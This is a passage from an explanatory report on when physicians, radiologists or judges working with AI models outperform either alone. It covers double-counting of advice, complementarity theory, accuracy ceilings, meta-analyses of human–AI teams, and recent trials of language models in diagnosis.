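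Giving the model too little weight cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who did only that would still move in the right direction, though not far enough, and gain from the advice. Of the three descriptions of behavior that the researchers compared, only the one with double-counting reproduced the drop in accuracy when CheXpert was unsure. This is an inference from how well each description fits the data, and it applies to the group as a whole. 48% of the radiologists improved with the model.

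A statistical formula that combined CheXpert's predictions with the radiologists' unaided estimates was more accurate than CheXpert alone. The formula scored 0.88 and CheXpert scored 0.85 on a measure of the chance of ranking a patient who has the condition above one who doesn't.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn this into a general theory. Let H be the information the person has and A the information the model provides. The value of any information, v, is the largest reduction in average loss that it would allow if someone used it perfectly. What the model can add for this person is then

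- v(A, H) − v(H)

and the actual benefit is this amount minus whatever the person loses by using the advice badly. A model's accuracy on its own reflects v(A), which may have little to do with either quantity. A model that repeats what the person knows can have a high v(A) and add almost nothing. The reverse is possible too. If a disease is so rare that neither the physician's evidence nor the model's is enough to justify treatment, each may be worth nothing alone and a lot in combination.

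In this theory, if people keep double-counting, the effect of improving the model depends on how much of the model's information they already have.

| Overlap in information | Weak model | Stronger model | Very strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The team is best | The team is best | The model alone is best |
| Intermediate | The person alone is best | The team is best | The model alone is best |
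| High | The person alone is best | The person alone is best, until the model overtakes | The model alone is best |

When the overlap is high, the person should not see the model's advice at any stage. These results are mathematical rather than experimental, and they assume that a better model draws on the same pool of sources as a weaker one. A new model that could also read a patient's old scans would change both the overlap and the accuracy.

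A buyer has reason to ask what information a model uses, because it may overlap with what the model's users already have. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, a summary of a discussion with two researchers, reports that Alex Moehring, a co-author of the radiology study, thinks a slightly weaker model could sometimes help people more if it were trained on information they don't already see, since they wouldn't count the same information twice. The summary gives no figures, but the suggestion fits the radiology results. The clinical history contained new information, whereas even a very good second reading of the same X-ray duplicates much of the radiologist's work.

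### Less checking with a better model

Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations at Wharton, argues in the same discussion that a more accurate model also gives people less reason to check it. When a model is nearly always right, workers can expect a careful review to find nothing, so they put in less effort, and it becomes expensive for an employer to keep them motivated to look.

A more accurate model can lead to more mistakes if people stop checking its answers. In the previous section's example, checking was worthwhile up to a confidence of about 97%. Suppose one model is right on 96% of cases and another on 97.5%, and each reports exactly that confidence every time. With the less accurate model, the person checks every answer, catches 60% of the mistakes and corrects 90% of those, which leaves about 18 mistakes per 1,000 cases. With the more accurate model, the person stops checking,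 which leaves 25.

The person is acting rationally, because the average score, counting the effort saved, rises from 0.78 points to 0.85. But a hospital that cares mainly about errors would want the checks to continue. It could make them quicker or require them for a random sample of cases.

The evidence that this happens in practice is weaker than the argument for it. In the mammogram experiment in the previous section, a run of correct suggestions came before the wrong ones. The results are consistent with this effect, but the experiment did not compare a good model with a poor one. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists were about 4% slower when they saw the predictions, whereas reduced effort would have made them faster. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, report from seven clinical case studies that people may correct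 a model less when it performs much better than they do, which a later section discusses.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which cites work by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey (2025) on highly reliable systems, instead attributes disappointing team performance to people stepping in too much. It argues that people responsible for a decision want to contribute something, underestimate how good the model is, and trust human judgment more than a machine's. In one study it describes, of lung cancer on CT scans, experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and the AI system about 80%. With a gap that large, the radiologist is wrong in most disagreements, so a radiologist who often overrides the system will lower the team's accuracy.

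Radiologists may stop examining scans themselves, or they may override the model too readily. Both problems get more serious as models improve, but they need different remedies. A hospital should make radiologists examine the scans if they have stopped doing so, but not if they override too readily, because a closer look would give them more chances to replace the model's right answers with wrong ones.

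### The case for the more accurate model

Accuracy still matters. In the example with two models, the models differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points, and the less accurate one was confident much more often. Suppose a third model is right on 98% of 90 cases and 80% of the other 10, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. The physician now decides only those 10 cases alone. The team is right 97.7% of the time and averages 0.888 points. Both figures are well above those for the team with either of the other models.

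The physician also adds little to that model's performance. Accepting all its answers would average 0.848 points, so the physician's work adds 0.04 points per case, compared with 0.192 with Model 1 and 0.36 with Model 2. Amin and colleagues' theory similarly predicts that automation eventually becomes the better choice at every level of overlap if models keep improving and people don't get better at using them.

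The experiments on training for the team also support choosing the more accurate model. On the synthetic dataset built for the study, the linear model could not fit the data well, and had to give up accuracy in one place to gain it in another. Training it for the team raised its realised utility to 0.654. The neural network, which could fit the data perfectly, reached 0.854 with ordinary training for accuracy and 0.911 when trained for the team. Switching to the more capable model therefore helped far more than changing what the weaker one was trained to do. Synced (2020), a technology news site, similarly reported that, in experiments, training models to complement people helped more when the model had limited capacity, because it then had to concentrate on the parts of the task it did best.

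People also seem to gain more from better advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues recorded participants' accuracy before and after they saw advice whose confidence the researchers had not exaggerated.

| Task | Advice alone | People before advice | People after advice | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 90.1% | 63.7% | 75.5% | 11.8 |
| Cities | 87.5% | 70.7% | 77.1% | 6.4 |
| Sarcasm | 78.1% | 72.7% | 76.1% | 3.4 |
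| Census income | 78.1% | 70.1% | 73.6% | 3.5 |

The two tasks with the most accurate advice show the largest gains. This only suggests that more accurate advice helps more, since the tasks differ in other ways, and people had the most room to improve on paintings. A cleaner test would give everyone the same cases and randomly assign each person a better or a worse model. Accuracy can also go unused. In the table, people's final answers on paintings were 14.6 points less accurate than the advice, and people with advice did not do better than the advice alone on any of the four tasks.

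A large lead in accuracy is therefore a good reason to choose a model, provided that it holds on the buyer's own cases. When two models are within a few points of each other, accuracy is a poor guide, and a buyer can learn more from this score:

- (share of cases accepted) × [(1 + β) × model's accuracy on them − β] + (share decided alone) × [(1 + β) × person's accuracy on them − β − λ]

The two accuracies should be measured on past cases with known outcomes. If the model's stated confidence is used instead, a model that exaggerates its confidence will score higher, as it did on Bansal and colleagues' measure. The person's accuracy should be measured on the cases that the particular model leaves undecided, which are often harder than average. In the opening example, if the physician were right on only 85% of the cases that Model 2 leaves, the team's average would drop from 0.768 to 0.648.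 Model 1 would then be the better choice if the physician were still right on 95% of the cases it leaves.

The score is still based on the assumption that people accept answers above the threshold and work through the others, so the best candidates need a trial with the people who will use them. A more accurate replacement from the supplier needs a trial too. Amin and colleagues note that earlier research by Bansal and others found that an update can improve a model's predictions but make the team perform worse, because people come to rely too much on the new version.

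## Estimating whether the team can beat both the person and the model

Before running an expensive trial, a hospital can often estimate how much a team could gain. It needs past cases that have known outcomes and were not in the model's training data, along with the model's answer to each case and the answer a person gave before seeing the model's output. Each case falls into one of four groups: both were right, only the person was right, only the model was right, or both were wrong.

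### Counting who was right

Suppose a physician is right on 80 of 100 cases and a model is right on 85. The number of cases where both are right, only the physician is right, only the model is right, or both are wrong could vary widely, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

| | Physician's correct cases all lie within the model's | Errors are independent | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
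| Both right | 80 | 68 | 65 |
| Only the physician right | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| Only the model right | 5 | 17 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Best result from choosing between their answers | 85 | 97 | 100 |

The bottom row is the team's maximum score, reached by choosing the right answer whenever either the physician or the model has it. It equals the model's 85 plus the cases that only the physician got right. In the first column, there are no such cases.

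In practice, the person's and the model's errors tend to overlap more than they would by chance. Campagner and colleagues give counts for seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered, saw a model's output and then made a final decision. The ceilings below follow from those counts.

| Study | Person alone | Model alone | Ceiling if errors were independent | Actual ceiling | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
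| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 77.3% |
| Heart tracings | 59.3% | 70.0% | 87.8% | 79.9% | 66.4% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 88.2% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73.0% | 83.5% | 95.5% | 92.9% | 77.9% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 77.7% | 80.8% | 95.7% | 89.7% | 80.3% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 96.5% | 94.6% | 84.2% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 76.9% | 72.9% | 93.7% | 87.0% | 80.2% |

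Every ceiling is lower than it would be if the person's and model's errors were independent, though sometimes only slightly. The ceilings are still about 9 to 16 points above the better of person and model, yet four of the seven teams did worse than the model alone. Only the spinal and colorectal studies used real AI systems. The other five simulated one, so the overlap between human and AI errors in those studies may not resemble that of a real product.

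The ceiling applies only when the team chooses between the person's first answer and the model's. In the spinal study, the final decision was right in 10 of the 14 cases where both the clinician and the model were initially wrong, presumably because the clinician looked again.

### Knowing which answer to take

Teams rarely get near the ceiling because someone has to know whose answer to take when the person and the model disagree. If errors are independent and the questions are yes-or-no, the physician and the model in the opening example disagree on 29 cases and are both right on 68. A team that picks the right answer in a fraction c of the disagreements gets 68 + 29c cases right. Always siding with the model gives 85, so the team has to choose correctly in more than 59% of disagreements to beat that. Choosing correctly in 70% gives about 88, still far from the ceiling of 97.

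Some of the cases that only the person got right may also be luck. Someone who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would be right on about half of the model's 15 mistakes. The ceiling would then be 92.5, even though the coin adds no information. A high ceiling is therefore only weak evidence in favour of a project, though a low one can rule it out.

Confidence is the obvious clue to who is right. Suppose the physician is sure about 50 cases and gets 49 of them right, and is unsure about another 50 and gets 31 right. If the model is right on 85% of the cases in each group, following the physician on the first 50 and the model on the rest gives 91.5 correct answers out of 100.

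A statistical formula can go further and combine the two probabilities. If the person's evidence and the model's are independent once the true answer is fixed, the correct combination is

- combined log odds = person's log odds + model's log odds − log odds of the base rate

If 10% of patients have a disease, and the physician and the model each put this patient's risk at 40%, the combined risk is 80%. Either estimate alone would lead to a "no", but combining them leads to a "yes". The same formula gives far too high a risk when both estimates come from the same shadow on an X-ray, because it double-counts that evidence, as described in the previous section.

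Steyvers and colleagues developed a fuller model of this kind in *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* (2022). According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026), the model combines the confidence of people and AI systems and gives conditions under which a mixed team beats a team of several people or several AI systems. The analysis assumes that whoever combines the answers already knows the model's parameters. Campagner and colleagues add that Bayesian models of this type often need strong assumptions, such as normally distributed quantities.

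Without such knowledge, even well-calibrated confidence can mislead. In this constructed example, the person and the model are both calibrated, and the team follows whichever is more confident.

| Cases | Person | Model | True answer | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Yes, 80% confident | Yes, 80% confident | Yes | Right |
| 15 | Yes, 80% confident | No, 60% confident | No | Wrong |
| 15 | No, 60% confident | Yes, 80% confident | No | Wrong |
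| 10 | No, 60% confident | No, 60% confident | Yes | Wrong |

The person and the model are each right on 75 cases, but the team is right on only 60. The team could get at most 90 right, by following the less confident of the two whenever they disagree. Anyone with these past cases could work out that rule, but nobody could do so from the confidence figures alone.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this problem is general. They consider fixed rules that turn calibrated probabilities from the person and the model into yes-or-no answers, and they count every mistake equally. Any such rule that never does worse than the less accurate of the two must in effect always follow the same one, except when the other is certain. If a calibrated person puts the probability at exactly 0% or 100%, following them is safe, as with Meehl's professor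 and his broken leg. A probability of 95% isn't enough, because the person may be right much less often when the model disagrees.

The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every possible set of cases, so a simple rule may still work well in a given hospital. Peng and colleagues identify two things that make success possible. One is independent errors, which nobody can ensure when a physician and a model examine the same patient. The other is data on how the two sets of answers relate to each other and to the truth. The four groups are the simplest form of such data, and recording the physician's and the model's confidence makes them far more useful.

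### Being better on different cases

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, ask when a team that weighs the two answers can win. They divide cases into types and assume that, on each type, the team's average loss lies somewhere between the person's and the model's:

- team's loss = w × person's loss + (1 − w) × model's loss

The person's weight w can differ between types, but it depends only on the two losses. Suppose the model is better overall. Subtracting the team's loss from the model's shows that the team wins when the average of w × (model's loss − person's loss) across all cases is above zero. The person therefore needs more weight on the types where they are better than the model. The team can't win if the person gets the same weight on every type, or if either the person or the model is at least as good as the other on every type.

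In one example, physicians grade a disease from 0 to 5 and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while the model is off by 0.5. Patient records come in two equally common types. The physician's answer gets a weight of 25% on type 1 and 75% on type 2.

| Type 1: physician's error, model's error | Type 2: physician's error, model's error | Team's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.65 | 0.53 |
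| 1.15, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 1.48, 0.53 | 0.02, 0.47 | 0.45 |

The weights and overall averages are the same in every row. The team beats the model only in the last two rows, where the difference between physician and model changes more from one case type to the other. In the last row, both do worse on type 1, so a team can beat the model even when the person and the model do worse on the same cases.

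In the second row, the team beats both the physician and the model overall, but its error on type 2 is 0.46, compared with 0.35 for the physician alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a team that beats both overall cannot also improve on the person for every type of case.

Their assumptions leave out the gain from averaging numerical estimates. If a physician's estimate of a tumour's size is 10 mm too high and the model's is 10 mm too low, the average is exactly right. In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) proves that such averaging can beat the case-by-case ceiling, whereas choosing between answers never can. For yes-or-no questions and the usual loss functions, a combined probability can beat the ceiling only if it falls outside the range of the two originals, as when two estimates of 40% become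 80%. Ferrario reserves the word "complementarity" for beating this ceiling, a stricter standard than the usual one. A team that got 90 cases right in the opening example would beat both the physician and the model but fail his test, because the ceiling there is 97.

### Using a model of uncertain quality

A hospital considering a new model may have few past cases with known outcomes. Byun and Wilder study a person who can see how the model's estimates compare with their own, but knows only a minimum for how closely the model's estimates track the truth. They look for a rule that is guaranteed to do at least as well as ignoring the model, and better in some circumstances. Such a rule would guarantee augmentation but not complementarity.

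Such a rule exists if the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If they may be positively correlated, and errors follow a normal distribution, it exists only when

- largest possible covariance of the errors < smallest possible covariance of the model's estimate with the truth × share of the variance in the person's estimates that is error

If the model's covariance with the truth is at least 0.5 and error makes up 60% of the variance in a novice's estimates, the novice can safely use the model only if the covariance between their errors and the model's stays below 0.3. For an expert whose error makes up 20% of the variance, the limit is 0.1, so experts need stronger evidence about a model before they can safely use it. If the person knew exactly how the model's estimates relate to the truth, any useful information it gave them that they didn't already have would help.

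Byun and Wilder then compared people's predictions with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a benchmark of forecasting questions and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Prompting the models to reason as contrarians cut the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. The guaranteed rule then reduced the average squared error by less than 1% on the forecasting questions and by about 6% on the survey experiments, compared with the best use of the human predictions alone. Newer models' errors may be more or less correlated with people's.

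### Testing for information the model lacks

To separate knowledge from lucky guesses, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, pair patients who look identical in the model's inputs and randomly swap the physicians' decisions within each pair. If the physicians used no relevant information beyond those inputs, the swaps should not increase mistakes on average. If the real decisions contain fewer mistakes than almost all of 1,000 shuffled versions, the physicians used relevant information that the inputs lacked.

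They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, whom physicians had either admitted or sent home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a points system with nine inputs, did about as well as the physicians or better. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have caught 98% of the patients who needed hospital care and given the right decision for 60% of all patients. The physicians caught 99% and made the right decision for 55%. Yet among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. The physicians were evidently using information outside the score, possibly including whether the patient takes blood thinners.

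This is strong evidence that the extra information exists, but not that there is much of it, since swapping made no difference in 956 of the 1,000 pairs. A model with more inputs might also capture this information. Few patients match exactly on hundreds of inputs, but the test also works with patients matched on the model's prediction. The test does not account for decisions that change the outcome, such as an admission that prevents a death.

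Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much the extra information is worth:

- added value of the person = best average score using the model's output and the person's judgment − best average score using the model's output alone

To estimate how much the person adds to the model, which matters for beating the model, an analyst fits one formula that predicts the outcome from the model's output and another that also uses the person's unaided judgment. For each case held back from the fitting, the analyst takes the decision with the best expected score under each formula, then compares the average scores. Replacing the first formula with one that uses only the person's judgment gives what the model adds to the person, v(A, H) − v(H) in Amin and colleagues' theory, which matters for beating the person.

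In practice, people may fall well short of both figures. Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate house prices with one of two models of nearly equal accuracy. One model used two features that the researchers had disguised so people couldn't interpret them. This model could in theory reduce people's average error by 4.6 percentage points beyond the best use of their own estimates, compared with 2.0 for the other. The actual reductions from people's first guesses were almost the same, at 6.2 and 6.0 points. A clear difference appeared only when the screen highlighted where the model had information people lacked, with reductions of 6.9 and 5.3 points. In data on spotting deepfake videos, the model's predictions held about 65% of the available value, but the decisions of people who had seen those predictions held only about 30%.

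Real information can also leave the decision unchanged. Suppose a court requires cash bail when the risk is 25% or higher, and the model puts a defendant's risk at 5%. If the judge's information could only move that estimate to 2% or 10%, a signature bond is the right decision either way. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that the value of consulting a person is the expected gain from the decisions that the person's information would change.

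The test covered five radiologists and five findings on chest X-rays, which gives 25 combinations. When false positives and false negatives counted equally, the radiologist's reading had some estimated value in all 25. When a false positive counted five times as much as a false negative, the reading had none in 18, although the readings and the model's predictions had not changed. A test for extra information therefore has to come with a calculation that accounts for how serious each kind of mistake is.

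### When to stop

When the model could be left to decide alone, finding that the person's judgment adds little is a good reason to drop the plan for a team. Suppose the best formula is right on 87 of 100 held-out cases and the model alone on 85. If a mistake costs $1,000, a team that used all the information perfectly would save $2,000 per 100 cases. Paying a radiologist $10 per case would cost $1,000, so the team would need to achieve half of the possible gain to break even. That is a lot to expect when four of the seven clinical teams did worse than the model alone.

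When a person will make the decision anyway, as with bail, the project should stop if the model adds almost nothing to that person's unaided judgment.

A low estimate of the team's possible gain justifies giving up on the team only if the top of the plausible range is also low under every reasonable weighting of mistakes. Even if a sample of 100 past cases has none that only the person got right, the true share could still be about 3%, which may matter when each such case is a cancer the model missed. The gain may also come mostly from one type of case, and a hospital could then keep the team only for that type.

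The past cases must also give the person a fair chance to contribute. A physician who judges old records from the file alone sees much the same information as the model and can't ask the patient about blood thinners. A low score then reflects how the exercise was set up, and the hospital should collect unaided judgments from physicians seeing real patients before it gives up on the team. Alur and colleagues caution against treating their test as a recommendation to automate, because it covers only one reason for keeping a person in the decision.

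## Learning from trials already run

The calculations in the previous section give the most that a team could gain. Earlier trials can help predict how much of that gain people will achieve, if the people, model and cases in those trials resemble the ones a hospital or court has in mind.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their search found 5,126 papers, and 74 met their criteria, which included reporting how the person alone, the model alone and the team each performed. The 74 papers describe 106 experiments, many with several versions, which gave 370 results.

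The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as the share of right answers or the error in an estimate. To put them on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g:

- g = (team's average score − average score of the person or model it is compared with) / standard deviation of the scores

The full formula adds a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points. If the scores also follow a bell curve, a team with a g of 0.64 over people alone scores higher than about 74% of them.

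| Team compared with | Experiments | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person alone | Model was the stronger | 0.74 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Better of person and model | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of person and model | Person was the stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of person and model | Model was the stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
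| Better of person and model | Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of person and model | Creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, then, the teams in these experiments showed augmentation but not complementarity. The result depended heavily on whether people or the model performed better alone. Teams usually outperformed both when people were better than the model. When the model was better, people improved a lot with its help but still scored below the model alone.

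Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the model was right 73% of the time on each. On the bird pictures described in the first section, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the model. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the model, which was worse than the model alone.

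A rough calculation supports their explanation. Suppose the person's errors were independent of the model's, and the team was right whenever both were right and wrong whenever both were wrong. Then the people looking at birds must have picked the right answer in about 86% of the cases where only one of the two had it. For hotel reviews the figure is about 60%, while always copying the model in those cases would have given 69%.

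Some of the shortfall may also be an artefact. Luck often slightly inflates the higher of two measured scores, so comparing the team with that score makes the team look slightly worse than it is. This bias is largest when there are few test cases, and Vaccaro and colleagues mention a study with as few as 15 images. It matters less when either the human or the AI is far ahead of the other, so it probably explains little of the −0.54.

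The average effect is a poor forecast for any one hospital. Real differences between experiments, rather than chance, accounted for 97.7% of the variation in results (a statistic called I²). The confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07 is for the average, and a new experiment could easily fall outside it. For example, if true effects had a standard deviation of 0.5 around the average of −0.23, about a third of new settings would show complementarity, and 95% of effects would fall between −1.21 and 0.75.

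Margondai, Rader and colleagues also point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that most of the experiments came before today's leading language models and often used simple classifiers. Vaccaro's team reached the same overall conclusion in the 2026 pooled analysis mentioned in the first section, so the age of the systems doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The basic arrangement is at least the right one for courts and clinics, since in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output.

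### Whether people had a chance to learn

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations of the model's output made no significant difference on average, and suggested that researchers pay less attention to them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* and reached a different view. They think most of the experiments gave people no opportunity to learn when the model was reliable. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies included outcome feedback, which shows participants the correct answer after each case.

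The table shows Berger and colleagues' estimates of g, comparing the team with the better of the person and the model. Brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true average under the researchers' statistical model.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

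Teams that received explanations without feedback clearly did worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better. Teams that also received feedback tended to do better, although the interval includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. One possible reason is that explanations make a model more persuasive whether or not the model is right, and people need to see outcomes before they can tell good explanations from bad ones.

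The evidence for this is thin. The estimate of 0.30 rests on 24 results from at most ten studies, none of which randomised feedback. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn. Berger and colleagues checked the other characteristics that Vaccaro's team had recorded and found that the pattern kept the same direction, but they could not check unrecorded ones. The benefit of feedback could also be larger than it looks, because most studies report only an average over all cases, including the early ones where participants had learned little.

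Feedback is also harder to provide in a hospital than in an experiment, because a radiologist may learn of a missed cancer years later or never. A hospital could have its physicians practise with the model on old cases with known outcomes before they use it on patients. The practice set should contain the model's mistakes at their usual rate, because a run of correct answers could build too much trust, as it may have done in the mammogram experiment described earlier.

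### Physicians with language models

The first well-known trial of this kind ran in late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, either with ordinary resources alone or with GPT-4 as well, a model now several generations old. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with ordinary resources alone had a median score of 74%, while GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%.

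Goh and colleagues suspected that the physicians lacked practice in prompting the model. In a later trial on how to manage patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), who summarise both trials in *AI Consilium*, report that in this trial too, physicians with GPT-4 did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to fix the problem by changing how physicians and the model worked together. They used the same six cases and gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to compare its own analysis with the physician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. They randomly assigned sessions of physicians to one of two workflows. In the AI-first workflow, the physician saw GPT-4's analysis before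 answering. In the AI-second workflow, the physician answered using ordinary resources, pasted the case and those answers into the system, and could then revise the answers.

| | Physicians | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| AI second | 43 | 146 | 82% |
| AI first | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | – | 30 | 87% |

The scores are percentages of the available points on a 19-point marking scheme. The scheme also rewards good evidence and sensible next steps, so a score of 85% does not mean that 85% of diagnoses were right. The first two rows show the same physicians before and after they saw the model's analysis, so their gain of 7 percentage points includes any improvement from looking at the case again.

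The three-point difference between the workflows could easily be chance, since the researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 16. In the AI-second group, scores on those parts rose in 36% of cases after the physician saw the model's analysis and fell in 8%. Everett and colleagues consider the whole trial exploratory.

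The trial also exposed a weakness in asking the model second. In a sample of 29 cases from each workflow, GPT-4's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases, where it had already received them, and in 3% of the AI-first cases. The physician's diagnoses seem to have influenced GPT-4's analysis even though its instructions were to disregard them. A second opinion that copies the first repeats its mistakes, which limits what the team can achieve. A hospital can avoid this by having the software send the model only the patient's details and show the model's analysis after the physician has answered.

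Everett and colleagues credit their custom instructions for the improvement over the 2024 trial, because physicians alone and GPT-4 alone scored similarly in both trials. That is plausible, but the physicians also differed in their experience with AI. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. Settling the question would take a trial that randomly assigned physicians to the ordinary chatbot or the custom version.

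### A small gain, and a faster diagnosis

Pooled trials show a modest benefit from giving physicians a language model. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an effect size (g) of 0.20 in favour of those with a model. Their update, which covers studies up to June 2026, includes 42 studies and found a g of 0.22 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.22 means that the average physician with a model would do better than about 59% of physicians without one.

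The estimate barely changed as the number of studies nearly tripled. Better models may still help, because the average mixes old models with new ones, and the effect varied between models and medical fields. Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings. The benefit is also much smaller than the 0.64 that Vaccaro and colleagues found for teams over people alone, possibly because their experiments included many online workers and students, who may have had more to gain than physicians.

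The ALLIANCE trial, by Kremer and colleagues, tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system that has European certification for medical use and that hospitals can already buy. The researchers recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway and gave them three difficult rheumatology cases from published reports. Everyone first answered unaided. Half then consulted Prof. Valmed and half used their usual search tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the results.

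| | Right at first | Right after consulting | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Usual search tools | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

The second group showed that looking things up in the ordinary way helped just as much. Without that group, the trial would have looked like a success, with accuracy up by half. The dermatology study of CORA had no such group, and neither did *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, in which 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mid-career physicians rose from 42% to 69% and senior ones from 59% to 83%. Gains of about 25 points are probably too large to come from a second look alone, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of them came from the model's suggestions.

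Whether the time Prof. Valmed saved is worthwhile depends on the costs set out earlier. At $200 an hour, 112 seconds of a physician's time is worth about $6. If a wrong diagnosis costs $1,000, one extra wrong diagnosis in every 160 would cancel the saving. ALLIANCE was far too small to rule out an increase of that size. With about 120 diagnoses in each group, the true difference in accuracy could be roughly 12 percentage points in either direction, and the use of only three cases adds further uncertainty.

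Physicians also became more confident than their accuracy justified. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that those who used Prof. Valmed averaged 57% confidence in their final answers, but 33% of those answers were right. The software alone was also right 33% of the time, and the researchers found signs that physicians relied on it too much. Only about a quarter of the participants were rheumatologists, so specialists might have used it more critically.

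An earlier trial in the same field, by a team that shares several members with ALLIANCE, had nearly the opposite result. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They were also slower, averaging 505 seconds per case instead of 287. A hospital that had read only one of the trials would have expected the wrong result from the other. The trials differed in their participants, software and cases, and any of these could explain the contrast.

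### When the model alone is far ahead

In October 2026, Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. It uses a language model to simulate a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses, order tests and argue over the results, while tracking the cost of each test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint from the project, describes how the system was evaluated on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, a second model holds the patient's file and reveals a finding only when asked for it.

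MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians did so in 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web search, according to Park (2026), reporting for the Korean news site iNews24. On a separate set of cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These figures affect how often a physician would have to choose correctly between their own answer and the model's to do better than the model alone. If their errors are independent, and the model is right in 83% of cases and the physician in 36%, only one of them is right in about 59% of cases. The model is right in nine out of ten of those, so the physician would need to choose correctly in more than 90% of them. With scores of 80% and 47%, the threshold is 82%, and it falls further as the model's lead shrinks. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports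 that an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases and physicians in 55%, which under the same assumption would give a threshold of about 62%.

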